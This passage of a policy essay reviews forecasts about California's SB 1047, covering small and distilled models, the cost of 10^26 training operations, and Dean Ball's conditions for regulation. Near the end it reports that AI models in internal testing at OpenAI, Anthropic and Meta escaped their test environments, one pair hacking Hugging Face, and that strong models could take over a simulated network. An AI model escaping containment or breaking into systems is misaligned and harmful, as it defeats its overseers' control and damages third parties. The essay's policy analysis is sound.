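Hammond and Alexander were partly right about the alliances. SB 1047's three sponsors signed the September letter alongside Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen. But the conservative Institute for Family Studies also signed it, and the letter is about catastrophic risk from frontier models, not actors' jobs or disinformation. The use-based rules that Mowshowitz and Ball feared mostly failed in the states, and Colorado repealed most of its own rules.

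OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). SB 1047's duties would have begun before training.

### Dangerous small models

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom wrote that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones SB 1047 covered. Ashwinee Panda expected distillation to make smaller models that dangerous.

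"As dangerous as large ones" could mean that a small model matches the largest models of its own time, or that it matches those of a year or two before. The second has clearly happened. In January 2025, only four months after OpenAI released the first o1 models, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which performed about as well as o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. R1's base model took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations to train, about a thirtieth of SB 1047's threshold. DeepSeek then used R1's answers to train much smaller models, and one with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks.

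Open-weight models have stayed close to closed ones since then, and in late 2026 the best open models trailed the best closed models by months. This gap is at most a rough guide to Newsom's claim, because an open model can also be enormous and benchmark scores don't measure danger. Still, it means that people will probably be able to get the capabilities of today's closed models from downloaded weights fairly soon, without the developer's safeguards.

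The first reading has less support. The incidents that alarmed legislators in 2026 involved the leading companies' models, not small ones. The best candidates for Newsom's "specialized" models are in biology. In 2025 researchers used Evo, a model trained on DNA with far fewer than 10^26 operations, to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Those viruses are harmless to people, and the developers had excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans from the training data. But no general-purpose chatbot of the time was known to have designed such viruses, so size was a poor predictor of this ability.

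If small models match the abilities of large ones after a delay, the largest models are still the right place to look first for new dangers, which favours SB 1047's approach to testing. But a fixed threshold would not provide lasting protection, because models below it would eventually gain the same dangerous abilities while the law stayed the same. Newsom was right about this gap, and the laws he and others have since signed do not close it.

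### What 10^26 operations cost

Chau wrote in May 2024 that if trends continued, the bill's thresholds would probably cover at least one model released within a year and "a wide range of models in roughly four years". The first forecast came true in February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch estimates took more than 10^26 operations to train. The second is not due until 2028. Wiener later added the $100 million floor, which would have slowed the growth in the number of covered models by exempting those that became cheap to train.

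The August guide has the more precise forecast. Mowshowitz was "very confident" that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by 1 January 2027. He also presumed that 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold for fine-tuning, would cost less than $10 million.

With H100 chips at $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million in 2024, so the price had to fall by a little under 30 per cent. DeepSeek put the final training run of R1's base model at about $5.6 million, also at $2 per chip-hour. At the same cost per operation, 10^26 operations would have cost about $170 million, and the price would have had to fall by about 40 per cent in two years.

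Newer chips make the forecast plausible. Nvidia's B200 does a little more than twice as many operations a second as the H100. At the same efficiency, 10^26 operations take about 31 million B200-hours, which cost less than $100 million if the chips rent for under about $3.20 an hour. Lower-precision arithmetic reduces the cost further. A large customer with a good contract could probably get the computing for less than $100 million by the end of 2026. SB 1047 would have used average market prices for cloud computing, which are higher than the best prices. At average prices the cost would be close to $100 million, though nobody ever had to calculate that average.

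The presumption about fine-tuning was too optimistic. For 3 × 10^25 operations to cost $10 million, a B200 would have to rent for about $1.10 an hour. At that rate, 10^26 operations would cost $33 million, less than a quarter of the 2024 price.

Supporters also said that the $100 million floor would keep small companies out of the bill, and the evidence for this is strong. More than 4,000 California startups had raised money in 2026 by August, according to PitchBook's figures in PYMNTS. Excluding OpenAI and Anthropic, the average was perhaps $40 million per startup, and a few very large rounds pull that average up. A typical startup could not have spent $100 million on computing for one model, even with no other expenses. The exceptions are companies such as Safe Superintelligence, which have few employees but billions of dollars.

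SB 1047's cost floor would have exempted more than small companies. By DeepSeek's figures, the training run behind R1 cost about an eighteenth of that floor, so the bill would not have covered one of the most capable models of early 2025.

### "Manifestly not the world we live in today"

Ball's best-known sentence about danger was a judgment about August 2024 only. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, he wrote that AI might become dangerous enough that releasing it without extensive government-mandated testing would be "wildly irresponsible", that publishing the weights of such models might become too risky, and that a company like Meta might publish them anyway. He thought this might be the world "next month, or next year, or in five years", but it was "manifestly not the world we live in today". If it were, he added, something like SB 1047 would be among the mildest responses. He promised to change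 his mind if new evidence appeared.

This describes August 2024 reasonably well. No model released by then had passed the bill's threshold, and the evidence of catastrophic capability was mostly extrapolation. Supporters would answer that they were legislating for later models, and that a law passed only after the evidence arrives may take effect too late. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act draft, for example, would take 18 months to start.

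By December 2026 Ball's first condition was largely met. Constantin reported that in late July two models OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, the site where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. No California disclosure rule applied to the break-in, and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

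By late 2026, government testers had also found that the strongest models, with their safeguards switched off and nobody defending the network, could take over a hardened simulated company network without human help. That is much closer to the cyberattacks in SB 1047 than Ball's phishing email was, although real networks have defenders and a successful break-in need not do $500 million of damage. Hashim and colleagues report that in December the National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. They also say the Trump administration's current practice amounts to approval before release, which suggests that officials who had opposed state regulation no longer thought untested releases acceptable.

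The second condition depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. If the lag remains a matter of months, models with these abilities will soon be available to download unless their developers hold them back. No one yet knows whether a company would knowingly publish such a model, which is Ball's third condition.

Ball changed his position as the evidence changed. The reasoning models that followed o1 impressed him, which was part of why he supported SB 53 in 2025, a year before the Hugging Face break-in. His promise to update was hard to check, because he had not said in 2024 which test result or incident would be enough.
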